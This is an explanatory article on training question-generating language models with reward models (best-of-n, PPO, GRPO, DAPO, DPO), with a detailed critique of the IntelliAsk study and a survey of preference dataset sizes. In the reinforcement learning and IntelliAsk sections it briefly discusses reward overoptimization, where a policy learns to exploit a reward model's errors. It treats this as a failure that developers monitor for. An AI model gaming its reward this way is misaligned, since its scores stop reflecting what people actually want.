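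Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the policy rarely writes the same thing twice. If the policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 for any n. This matters for short questions, since eight samples may well include "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" several times. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the reward model can prefer the selected output to a single output from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 89% at eight samples, and going to 64 raises it by less than ten points.

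Best-of-n is a good first test because it needs no further training, and annotators can check whether the selected questions are better. But the policy has to generate n questions every time someone uses the system. Touvron and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning the policy on the best responses, a method called rejection sampling. At first they used only responses from the most recent policy, and the third version of the model got worse at writing rhyming poetry. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

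### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The danger is that the policy will move towards questions that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, which is known as overoptimization. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and train the policy to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

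The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy generates the question about the version 5% of the time and the current policy generates it 30% of the time. The question is now six times as likely, and ln 6 is about 1.79. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.79, or about 0.18, which lowers the question's score from 1.5 to 1.32.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal policy under this objective multiplies each question's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the version question scores 1.0 higher than the wifi question and β is 1, its probability relative to the wifi question becomes 2.7 times what it was at the start. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy almost never generates the wifi question. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward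 model is accurate and stops it from producing the same high-scoring answer every time.

Some recent training methods drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models on mathematics, omits it because a model learning to reason has to change a great deal. But DAPO's reward comes from checking the final answer against the correct one, so it stays accurate however far the model drifts. A learned reward for questions can become less accurate as the model drifts, so it makes sense to keep the penalty.

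The algorithm also needs a baseline for whether a score is good for this particular post. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm in RLHF, uses a second network called a value model to predict the score the policy will get. If the prediction is 1.1 and the version question gets 1.5, the question's advantage is roughly 0.4, and PPO makes it more likely. PPO also limits each update. With a typical setting, once a word's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further in that update does not improve the training objective. The main difficulty is the value model, which takes memory and training and can make poor predictions.

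### How GRPO compares a group of questions

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the value model with a comparison between several questions about the same post. The policy writes a group, often of eight, and the reward model scores them all. Each question's advantage is:

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the reward is simply 1 if the model predicts that the answer would help and 0 if not, and only the version question gets a 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The version question's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, or about −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

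GRPO then assigns the question's advantage to every word in it. The update makes the words of the version question more likely and those of the other seven less likely, with the same kind of limit as PPO. Lambert notes that standard GRPO puts the drift penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. GRPO also averages over the words in each question, so a word in a 40-word question counts a quarter as much as one in a 10-word question. As a result, it discourages long, rambling questions less strongly. DAPO avoids this by counting every word equally.

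The fewer good questions in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. If four of the eight score 1, the advantages are +1 and −1. If seven do, the good ones get +0.38 and the bad one −2.65. If only one does, it gets +2.65. This gives rare successes a large effect, along with rare mistakes by the reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores 5% of bad questions as 1, it will make at least one such mistake in about a third of groups with eight bad questions. When it makes just one, that question gets +2.65, and training makes the policy more likely to generate similar questions.

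Dividing by the standard deviation causes a similar problem when the reward model gives finely graded scores, as Bradley–Terry models do. If the eight scores run from 0 to 7 in steps of 1, the best question has an advantage of +1.53. It has the same advantage if the scores run from 2.00 to 2.07 in steps of 0.01, although differences that small may be only noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were exact.

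The problem can also arise if the reward is the share of people who approve of an output. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, an item that one of 40 people named can receive the same advantage as one that all 40 named. With this kind of reward, one model's training broke down after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled its output length.

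Wang and colleagues' chatbot experiments give some indirect support for leaving out the division. They compared PPO with a version of REINFORCE, an older algorithm, that subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the result equals GRPO's advantage without the division, apart from a constant factor. REINFORCE scored 85.0 on the chatbot benchmark Arena Hard, and PPO scored 58.6. However, GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses, and Wang and colleagues didn't test GRPO itself.

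### Rewards with several criteria

A reward made of several criteria loses information if the developer adds up the scores before computing the advantages. Suppose one question in a group of eight meets only the relevance criterion and the other seven fail every criterion. The relevant question's advantage is +2.65. If it were also helpful, its total would be 2 instead of 1, but the group's standard deviation would double too, so its advantage would still be +2.65.

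*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate advantage for each criterion and then adds them. The question that passes both criteria now gets +5.29, twice as much as the question that passes one. The method then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to keep their overall size stable. In tests on mathematics, programming and using software tools, it worked better than ordinary GRPO, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. Simply leaving out the division was not enough in the tool test, because the model failed to learn the required output format.

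Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to optimize whichever reward is easiest, even if the developer gives it less weight. For question generation, the easy reward is probably clarity, since a policy can learn to write clear questions about wifi cards long before it learns what to ask. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues make the easy reward depend on the hard one. A question would get credit for clarity only if its helpfulness score was above some threshold, so clarity could no longer compensate for a useless answer.

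### When all eight questions score the same

If all eight questions get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this for yes/no rewards. If each question has a chance p of scoring 1, all G questions in a group will match with probability:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

A policy that writes a helpful question one time in eight would waste 34% of its groups of eight. If it did so only one time in twenty, it would waste 66%. Bay and Yearick estimated the wasted share at 44% on a large set of mathematics problems.

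DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. In the original experiment, adding this step raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit with groups of eight, and the step required more computation. So discarding groups isn't certain to produce a better policy.

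It also removes the contexts where the policy most needs to improve. If the policy almost never generates a useful question about research papers with difficult mathematics, nearly all of its groups for those papers will score 0, and DAPO will discard them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead samples more outputs for harder prompts, so that at least one is likely to succeed. The number of samples needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 samples capture 95% of the available training signal when the policy succeeds half the time, but 69 are necessary when it succeeds 5% of the time. If the policy never succeeds, extra samples won't help, and writing some good example questions for SFT is probably a better use of people's time.

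### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If the ideal policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be worked out from the policy:

r = β ln(policy's probability / starting policy's probability) + a term that depends only on the context

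The last term is the same for both questions in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])

A is the chosen question, B is the rejected one, π is the policy's probability of writing a question, π₀ is the starting policy's, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Before training, the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the policy then doubles the probability of the version question and halves that of the wifi question, the loss falls to 0.63. Updates are larger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

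DPO suits a team with little computing power and a fixed set of pairs, preferably written by its own SFT policy. It needs only the policy and a frozen copy, and doesn't have to generate any questions during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

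However, the team has no separate model to score new questions, so it can't use best-of-n, filter out bad questions or check a later policy without asking annotators again. In principle, the formula for r can score a question using the DPO policy, but Zhong and colleagues report that such implicit rewards are generally less accurate than a dedicated reward model.

DPO also gives the policy no feedback on the new questions it writes during training. Suppose the policy stops asking about wifi cards and starts asking "Have you tried reinstalling Ubuntu?" Unless that question, or one like it, is in the original pairs, nothing in the training will discourage it. With reinforcement learning, the reward model would at least score it.

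This may be why DPO did worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used a much larger, 70-billion-parameter model. Three versions of DPO scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, below PPO, REINFORCE and the starting model, which scored 55.7. They improved on the starting model on two other benchmarks. Developers can repeat DPO with new pairs from the updated policy, as *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes, but a person or a model then has to label those pairs.

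### Keeping the reward model up to date

A reward model trained on the first policy's questions becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Suppose the original pairs mostly compared short, specific questions with long, vague ones, and the reward model learned to prefer short questions. That works until the policy writes only short questions and the reward model has to score ones like "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" and "Which Ubuntu?", where length is no longer a useful guide.

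*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this problem can persist even with unlimited labelled data from the first policy. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly, training fits the best approximation for the questions in that data, but a different approximation may be best for the questions the policy generates later.

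Touvron and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new comparisons every week. Before each new round of training, annotators compared responses from the latest versions of the chatbot, and the team updated the reward model with their choices. The team trained five RLHF versions and collected over 1.4 million comparisons. They also held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. If they had tested only on the first version's output, accuracy could have stayed the same every week while the reward model got worse at judging the latest version's output.

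More recent projects still alternate between training the two models, though the feedback doesn't always come from hired annotators. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a system for placing advertisements in chatbot responses, freezes the current policy, collects feedback from users, updates the reward model and then updates the policy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the cycle much shorter. At every training iteration, the researchers use one part of the dataset to update the model that scores the policy's critiques, then apply that model to the rest.

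Between updates, developers can look for signs that the reward model is failing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and examining outputs that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. It also advises testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it, since scores could rise either because the questions have improved or because the policy has found the reward model's weaknesses.

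Few question-generation projects could afford weekly batches, especially with expert annotators. A small project can still save part of its annotation budget until the policy has trained for a while, then have annotators judge the questions it is writing. The highest-scoring questions are the most useful to check because they have the most influence on what the policy learns next.

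## How did one project get from 572 expert judgements to a trained question generator?

In *Preference Optimization for Review Question Generation Improves Writing Quality*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the questions reviewers ask about research papers. They collected expert judgements, trained a reward model called IntelliReward on them, and used it to train the question writer, IntelliAsk. The study has also appeared under the title *IntelliAsk*. IntelliAsk wrote better questions than the model it started from, but far weaker ones than human reviewers, and IntelliReward may be less accurate than its headline figure suggests.

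### Collecting reviewers' questions

The team started with every public review from ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews on OpenReview. The review form has a field for questions, but when the team read 100 reviews, they found that reviewers often asked questions in other fields too, such as the one for weaknesses. So they had Gemini 2.0, a Google language model, copy the questions word for word from three fields, and they checked 500 of the results by hand.

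This produced about 151,000 questions. Many were trivial, repetitive or rude, so the team filtered them in four steps.

| What the filter removed | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Questions under 100 characters | 34,000 | 117,000 |
| Near-duplicates | 22,000 | 95,000 |
| Non-technical content, such as typo corrections and unprofessional remarks | 41,000 | 54,000 |
| Vague, speculative or unsupported questions | 38,500 | 15,500 |

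A language model applied the last two filters, following written rules. After each step, the team read about 1,000 questions to check that the filter wasn't discarding good ones. The remaining 15,500 questions covered 5,841 papers, and the team kept 2,300 of them for testing.

Some of the rules are debatable. One rejects any request for results that the paper doesn't report. Its examples include a reviewer's request for a stricter accuracy measure because it could matter more in real applications, which many authors would consider fair. A model trained to imitate the filtered set would be trained on few such requests.

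### Judging 572 questions

For the human judgements, the team randomly chose 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Three language models, OpenAI's o3, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, each wrote one question about every paper. For each paper, the team added a question from a real reviewer and hid the source of all four. Annotators judged 572 question-paper pairs, and passed a paper to someone else if it was entirely outside their field.

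The experts answered yes or no on three criteria for each question. Effort means the question takes real thought to answer. Evidence means specific content from the paper supports the question. Grounding means the question is about what the paper contains and isn't so generic that it would fit almost any other paper.

| Criterion | A question that passes | A question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Why does one version of a method take longer to train than another, if both train the same number of values? | How does the method adapt to differences in users' data? (The abstract already explains this.) |
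| Evidence | The paper says its method avoids slow gradient computation, but doesn't the method use gradients too? | What changes made the recommendation system better? |
| Grounding | Why does the method in Section 4.2 modify only certain attention weights? | How does the system balance taxi delays against throughput, and how does it compare with earlier work? |

These examples are shortened from the study. The annotators distinguished evidence from grounding, although the two sound alike. They gave o3's questions a yes for grounding 36% of the time and for evidence only 12%.

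The study's labels are absolute ratings, although it describes them as human preferences. IntelliReward therefore had no labels showing which of two questions experts preferred when both got three yeses.

The annotators originally used a scale from 1 to 5. A quarter of the way through, the team found that over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5, and switched to yes/no. The middle of the scale was adding little information, perhaps because the annotators saw these qualities as present or absent, or perhaps because they weren't sure what a 3 should mean.

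The annotators were four of the study's own authors. Sharma, Vats and colleagues state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) submitted with the paper that nobody else judged any questions. This suited a small project because the authors could read machine learning papers and knew exactly what the criteria meant. But they also had a stake in the result, and the final evaluation again used four expert annotators from the team. Hiding each question's source helps, though people who have worked on a model for months may recognize its style.

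Sharma and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa and described it as high. This suggests that the four annotators, all co-authors, applied their criteria consistently, but other reviewers might apply the criteria differently, and the papers' authors might not find the preferred questions helpful.

### Building IntelliReward

A few hundred examples is very little data for retraining a large language model, so the team left the model unchanged and trained only a small addition to it. The model is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with downloadable weights and which has about 20 billion parameters. It reads the paper's text, the question and some instructions, then generates output. IntelliReward uses the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing each token (a word or part of a word), and ignores the words of the output.

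IntelliReward combines the states from the last 50 output tokens into one list of 2,880 numbers. It passes the list to three small networks called heads, one for each criterion. Each head divides the list into segments, uses attention layers to relate the segments to each other, and outputs yes or no. Only the heads change during training, and the loss is the sum of their cross-entropy losses. Training took less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

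The reward is the number of yeses, from 0 to 3. This is simpler than adding up the probabilities, but it discards information, because a question that a head rates 51% likely to pass gets the same credit as one rated 99% likely.

The team also tried a simpler head, other ways of reading the internal state, and training the base model along with the heads. The table gives the average accuracy across the three criteria.

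| Internal state used | Simple head, frozen base | Simple head, trained base | Attention head, frozen base | Attention head, trained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling over tokens | 62% | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| Last 50 tokens | 65% | 67% | **72%** | 73% |
| Last 128 tokens | not reported | 66% | 71% | 72% |

The type of head mattered most, with the attention head adding six or seven points in every comparison. Pooling the last 50 tokens added three or four points, but increasing that to 128 tokens lowered the score by one. Training the base model added only one or two points. The team chose the version with a frozen base model, which scored 72%, one point lower than with training, and avoided updating 20 billion parameters.

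These results suggest that gpt-oss-20b already represents much of what the annotators were judging, and that the difficulty is extracting that information. When the team fine-tuned the same model to predict the labels directly, its accuracy was only 37%. For a project with few labels, training a small head on a frozen model therefore looks like a good first attempt. This takes little enough compute to try several designs, although choosing the best of eleven on the same test questions slightly overstates its performance.

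### Is 72% accuracy good?

IntelliReward predicted the annotators' labels much better than the other models the team tested. GPT-5 averaged 53% without tuning. Fine-tuning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37% to 53% and GPT-4.1 from 32% to 36%.

But accuracy, like raw agreement between annotators, can be misleading when most questions deserve the same label. In the study's human evaluation, 54% of human reviewers' questions passed on effort, compared with 32% of o3's, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 2% of Qwen2.5-32B's. In an equal mix of the four, 28.5% would pass, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71.5% of the time. The following comparison uses the same calculation for the other criteria.

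| Judge | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 28.5% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| IntelliReward | 70% | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Always "no" (calculated) | 71.5% | 82% | 71% | 75% |

On this estimate, IntelliReward is slightly less accurate than a judge that always answers "no". The true figure depends on the mix of questions in the test split, which Sharma and colleagues don't give, but the other judges' results suggest that most of the correct answers were "no". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy of 28% is close to what it would get by always answering "yes". If half the labels had been "yes", a judge that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%, and a score of 28% would mean that Qwen2.5-7B was systematically getting the answers backwards.

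GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have scored badly mainly because they were too generous. A generous judge can still rank questions correctly, and a developer can correct for generosity by asking for a score and raising the pass mark. The study doesn't test this. Its comparison shows that IntelliReward matched the annotators' strictness much better than the other models did, but it doesn't necessarily show that IntelliReward was better at telling which of two questions was stronger.

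The best evidence for IntelliReward is in the study's appendix, which reports accuracy separately for questions that the annotators passed and questions that they failed. Accuracy was above 70% for both groups on every criterion. A judge that failed every question would be 100% accurate on the failed questions and 0% accurate on the passed ones, so IntelliReward must have learned something about the questions.

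IntelliReward must also have learned more than how to tell human questions from generated ones. With the same equal mix, a judge that passed every human question and failed every generated one would average 76% accuracy, higher than IntelliReward's. But it would recognize only 47% of the questions that passed on effort, well short of 70%.

However, the appendix figures are hard to reconcile with IntelliReward's scores for language models. If its accuracy on both groups is above 70%, it can't be far above, because its overall accuracy on effort is 70%. It must then wrongly pass nearly 30% of the questions that fail on effort. If it made this mistake equally often for every source, even a model that never wrote a question requiring effort would get an effort score of nearly 0.30. Yet it gave GPT-5 0.09 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.00.

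One possible explanation is that most of the questions IntelliReward wrongly passes were written by humans. That would do less harm in training, where it scores only generated questions. The study doesn't report IntelliReward's scores for human questions, which would help test this. Sharma and colleagues include human questions in the table of automatic scores on their project page, but the scores listed for them came from the annotators.

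The team also do not report the size of the test split. They mention "300 prompts" in the annotation test set, but 300 is also the number of papers in the whole annotation study. If they held back a tenth of the 572 pairs, the test split would have about 57 questions and 171 labels. One percentage point of average accuracy would then be fewer than two labels, so small differences between the versions of IntelliReward would mean very little.

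### Training the question writer

The team first tried SFT on the filtered human questions, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that could take in 14,000 tokens of each paper. A day of training on four graphics processors raised its total IntelliReward score from 0.02 to 0.03 out of 3. OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer, which other researchers had fine-tuned to write whole reviews, each scored 0.10.

For a paper about a variant of DQN, a reinforcement learning method, OpenReviewer generated the question "Why did you not compare to other DQN variants?" A reviewer could ask that about almost any paper on a DQN variant. The human reviewer asked for a more exact figure than the paper's vague statement that the new method takes "1 to 2 times more time to run".

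IntelliAsk's question about the same paper cited a theorem, noted that the paper didn't describe how the constants in the error bound grow, and asked what happens to them as a key setting increases. It is much more specific than OpenReviewer's question, but it is over 100 words long and contains several questions, so an author might find the human reviewer's question easier to answer.

The team produced IntelliAsk by training Qwen2.5-7B with DAPO and Qwen3-32B with GRPO, both reinforcement learning methods. The table gives IntelliReward's scores on the test set, where each criterion is scored from 0 to 1.

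| Model | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IntelliAsk-7B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Sharma and colleagues contrast the 0.55 with the low scores of the models trained by SFT. Those models are about a quarter of the size, though, and Qwen3-32B had already scored 0.28 without any of this training. The team didn't report results for a 32B model trained by SFT, so the fairer comparison is between the two 7B models, where reinforcement learning reached 0.17 and SFT reached 0.03. This still favors reinforcement learning, but the scores come from IntelliReward, and only the reinforcement learning model was trained to raise them.

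The 32B model improved unevenly. Its effort score more than quadrupled and its grounding score more than doubled, but its evidence score fell from 0.13 to 0.12. This is surprising because IntelliReward was most accurate on evidence. Adding up the three criteria may have contributed, because the policy can raise its total through effort and grounding without citing the paper's results more often.

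The 7B model's small gain is probably partly due to how rarely it succeeded at first. If about 2% of its questions earned any reward, DAPO would have discarded about 85% of its groups of eight (0.98⁸) because every question in them scored zero. Qwen3-32B would have had far fewer such groups. A team in this position might do better to start with a stronger model than to collect more labels for the reward model.

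IntelliReward also scored questions from models that were absent from its training data. That data contained questions from o3, Gemini, Qwen2.5-32B and human reviewers, but none from Qwen3-32B or from IntelliAsk during its training. The team don't describe a second round of annotation to update the reward model. In the model card *IntelliAsk-Qwen3-32B*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues acknowledge limited computing power, short training runs and a small annotation budget. The short runs may have helped, since they gave the policy less time to learn to exploit IntelliReward's errors.

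### What the annotators thought of the result

Because IntelliAsk was trained to raise its IntelliReward score, a higher score couldn't prove that its questions were better. The team therefore had four expert annotators judge questions about more than 100 test papers without knowing who or what had written the questions.

| Source | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Annotators' total | IntelliReward's total |
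|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 | not reported |
| o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | not reported |

The annotators and IntelliReward ranked o3, IntelliAsk and Gemini in the same order. If IntelliAsk had been overoptimized, its automatic score should have been higher than the annotators' score. It was lower, as it was for the other two models. This is the study's most encouraging result for training on a few hundred labels, although the comparison covers three models and the annotators came from the same team that supplied the labels.

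IntelliAsk's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence. Per 100 questions, IntelliAsk got one more yes for effort, five more for grounding and no more for evidence, a difference that could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether the annotators judged the two models' questions together, because the study uses the same table for this evaluation and for the original annotation study, which took place before IntelliAsk existed.

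The gap between IntelliAsk and human reviewers is much larger. IntelliAsk's total score was 42% of the reviewers', and the difference was greatest on evidence, where reviewers scored more than three times as high. The reviewers' own questions still failed on evidence more than half the time, so the annotators' standard was demanding. The rival language models were all released in 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how newer models would compare.

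The annotators also compared IntelliAsk-32B's questions directly with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, choosing the better question each time. IntelliAsk won between 81% and 96% of these comparisons. The result against Qwen3-32B, which the annotators hadn't scored in the main evaluation, is especially useful because IntelliAsk started from that model. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning improved the questions.

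IntelliAsk won these comparisons against weak opponents, whose automatic scores were 0.28 to 0.38. The comparisons left out o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were much closer to IntelliAsk's. IntelliAsk failed most of the criteria when the annotators judged its questions separately, so these wins don't mean that it writes good questions most of the time.

### Picking the best of sixteen

The team also used IntelliReward for best-of-n. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write sixteen questions for each of 300 prompts, then averaged across the prompts the highest score among the first one, two, four, eight or sixteen questions.

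| Questions to choose from | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.13 |

More than half of the improvement came from the first four questions, so a developer could stop there and skip the other twelve. But the scores would have gone up even if IntelliReward's scores were random, because the highest of sixteen random scores is usually higher than the first. The selection is useful only if people also prefer the selected questions. Annotators looked through some of them, but the team presents only a few examples and doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

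One of those examples, which received the full 3 points, is a GPT-5 question about whether the authors meant a different formula, because an equation seems to subtract two identical terms. This is an excellent question if the error is in the paper. But IntelliReward's input is text extracted from a PDF by software that can garble equations. IntelliReward can't tell whether the error came from that software, and none of the three criteria covers whether a question's premise is true.

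The results for a single question are also inconsistent with the main test. GPT-5 averages 1.27 for a single question and 0.45 in the main test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 0.69 and 0.51, so their ranking reverses. The two tests used different papers and may have used different settings, but the team don't explain the difference. Until someone does, comparing IntelliReward's scores across sets of papers is risky.

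### Claims that changed between versions

The preprint also reports "first page bias", the share of a question's content words that appear on the first page of the paper. A high figure might mean that the model relied on the introduction. The abstract says that existing approaches draw over 50% of their question words from the first page, but in the preprint's tables only Qwen2.5-32B and OpenReviewer are above 50%, and most of the others are well below.

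According to the preprint's text, IntelliAsk-32B had the lowest first-page bias, at 21.4%, but the tables give lower figures for o3 (16.8%) and GPT-5 (18.6%). Sharma and colleagues repeat the claim on the project page, calling the figure the lowest "among all models". Their model card correctly limits the claim to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

It's also doubtful that a lower figure is better. Human reviewers had a first page bias of 28.2%, higher than IntelliAsk, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet their questions got the best ratings by far. A question about a paper's main claim will share words with the introduction, even if the reviewer has read every page.

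The version that Sharma and colleagues published in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has a more careful abstract. It omits the 50% figure and states only that IntelliAsk relies less on the first page. It still gives DAPO as the training method, but the improvements it reports are for the 32B model, which the team trained with GRPO.

The published title says the training "improves writing quality", which refers to writing in general. IntelliAsk-32B scored 8.31 out of 10 on WritingBench, a test of tasks such as reports and business letters, compared with 8.07 for Qwen3-32B. The score on MuSR, a reasoning test, also rose from 64.7% to 68.3%. These gains are modest, and without a second model trained on some other reward, we can't tell whether they came from learning to ask questions or whether any similar training would have produced them.

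The title of *IntelliAsk* ends with "via RLVR", which normally stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and usually describes training where software can check an answer, as in mathematics. IntelliReward instead predicts what annotators would say, so training with it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the published abstract, Sharma and colleagues promise to release the expert annotations. In June 2026, the study's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, listed one model from the team and no dataset, though they may have put the annotations elsewhere. With the annotations and the test split, other researchers could count the "no" answers and check whether IntelliReward is more accurate than a judge that rejects every question.

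## How many labelled examples does a reward model need?

There is no fixed number. A few hundred labels can be enough for a narrow criterion if the reward model builds on a strong language model. However, the main evidence for this in question generation is IntelliReward, which used 572 judgements and whose accuracy is open to doubt. A few thousand labels is a safer target for a project that needs one kind of question. Developers of general-purpose reward models have used from about ten thousand labels to tens of millions, although hired annotators made few of the labels in the largest datasets.

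The size of a dataset alone is a poor guide to how good the reward model will be. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that the best reward models on one public leaderboard were trained on from 10,000 to over 700,000 examples. Most measurements of how accuracy grows with the number of labels come from work on chatbots and summarization, so a question-generation project can expect a curve of similar shape but not the same numbers.

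### What counts as one label

Published counts of labelled examples use different units. MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, has 5,323 prompts, 10,461 pairs of responses and four judgements of each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). That makes about 42,000 judgements, and any of the three totals could be reported as the number of examples. A developer has to pay for every judgement, but how well the reward model handles new contexts may depend more on the number of prompts.

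Rankings produce especially large numbers of comparisons. Annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine outputs per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 training prompts yielded roughly ten times that many pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues instead had annotators pick the best of four outputs. Each choice shows that one output beats the other three, but not how those three compare.

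Counts of the same dataset can differ. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot responses, while *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 12,000 pairs. The gap may be partly because the WorldPM team used only the helpfulness scores, and a pair with equal scores gives no preference to train on. A pair count can also understate the annotators' work. Three to five people judged each pair in HelpSteer2, and as many did in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which kept the three judgements that agreed most.

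### Published dataset sizes

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to teach GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and 60,000 to teach it to summarize. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took annotators thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison. Research papers are far longer than Reddit posts, and an expert who needs twenty minutes per paper would take about 670 hours to judge one question about each of 2,000 papers.

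OpenAI also released 19,578 comparisons from *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web. *HelpSteer* (2023) instead collected absolute ratings of 37,120 samples from about 200 annotators.

The largest recent datasets depend much less on annotators. WorldPM's 15 million pairs come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more net votes counts as the better one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People verified a small portion, which language models used as examples to check other pairs.

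Researchers who study the effect of dataset size often use a large reward model instead of people to label examples, because they need more labels than they could afford to buy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) both use this method.

| Project | Labels | Who or what made them |
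|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, story style | 5,000 best-of-four choices | People |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 best-of-four choices | People |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | People |
| *WebGPT* | 19,578 comparisons | People |
| InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,207 prompts, giving roughly ten times as many pairs | People |
| Touvron and colleagues | Over 1.4 million comparisons | People |
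| *HelpSteer* | 37,120 rated samples | People |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 to 12,000 comparisons, with three to five judgements each | People |
| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons for 5,323 prompts, with four judgements each | People |
| Gao and colleagues | 100,000 comparisons | A reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | 300,000 comparisons for 1,000 prompts | A reward model |
| *WorldPM* | 15 million comparisons | Forum users' votes |
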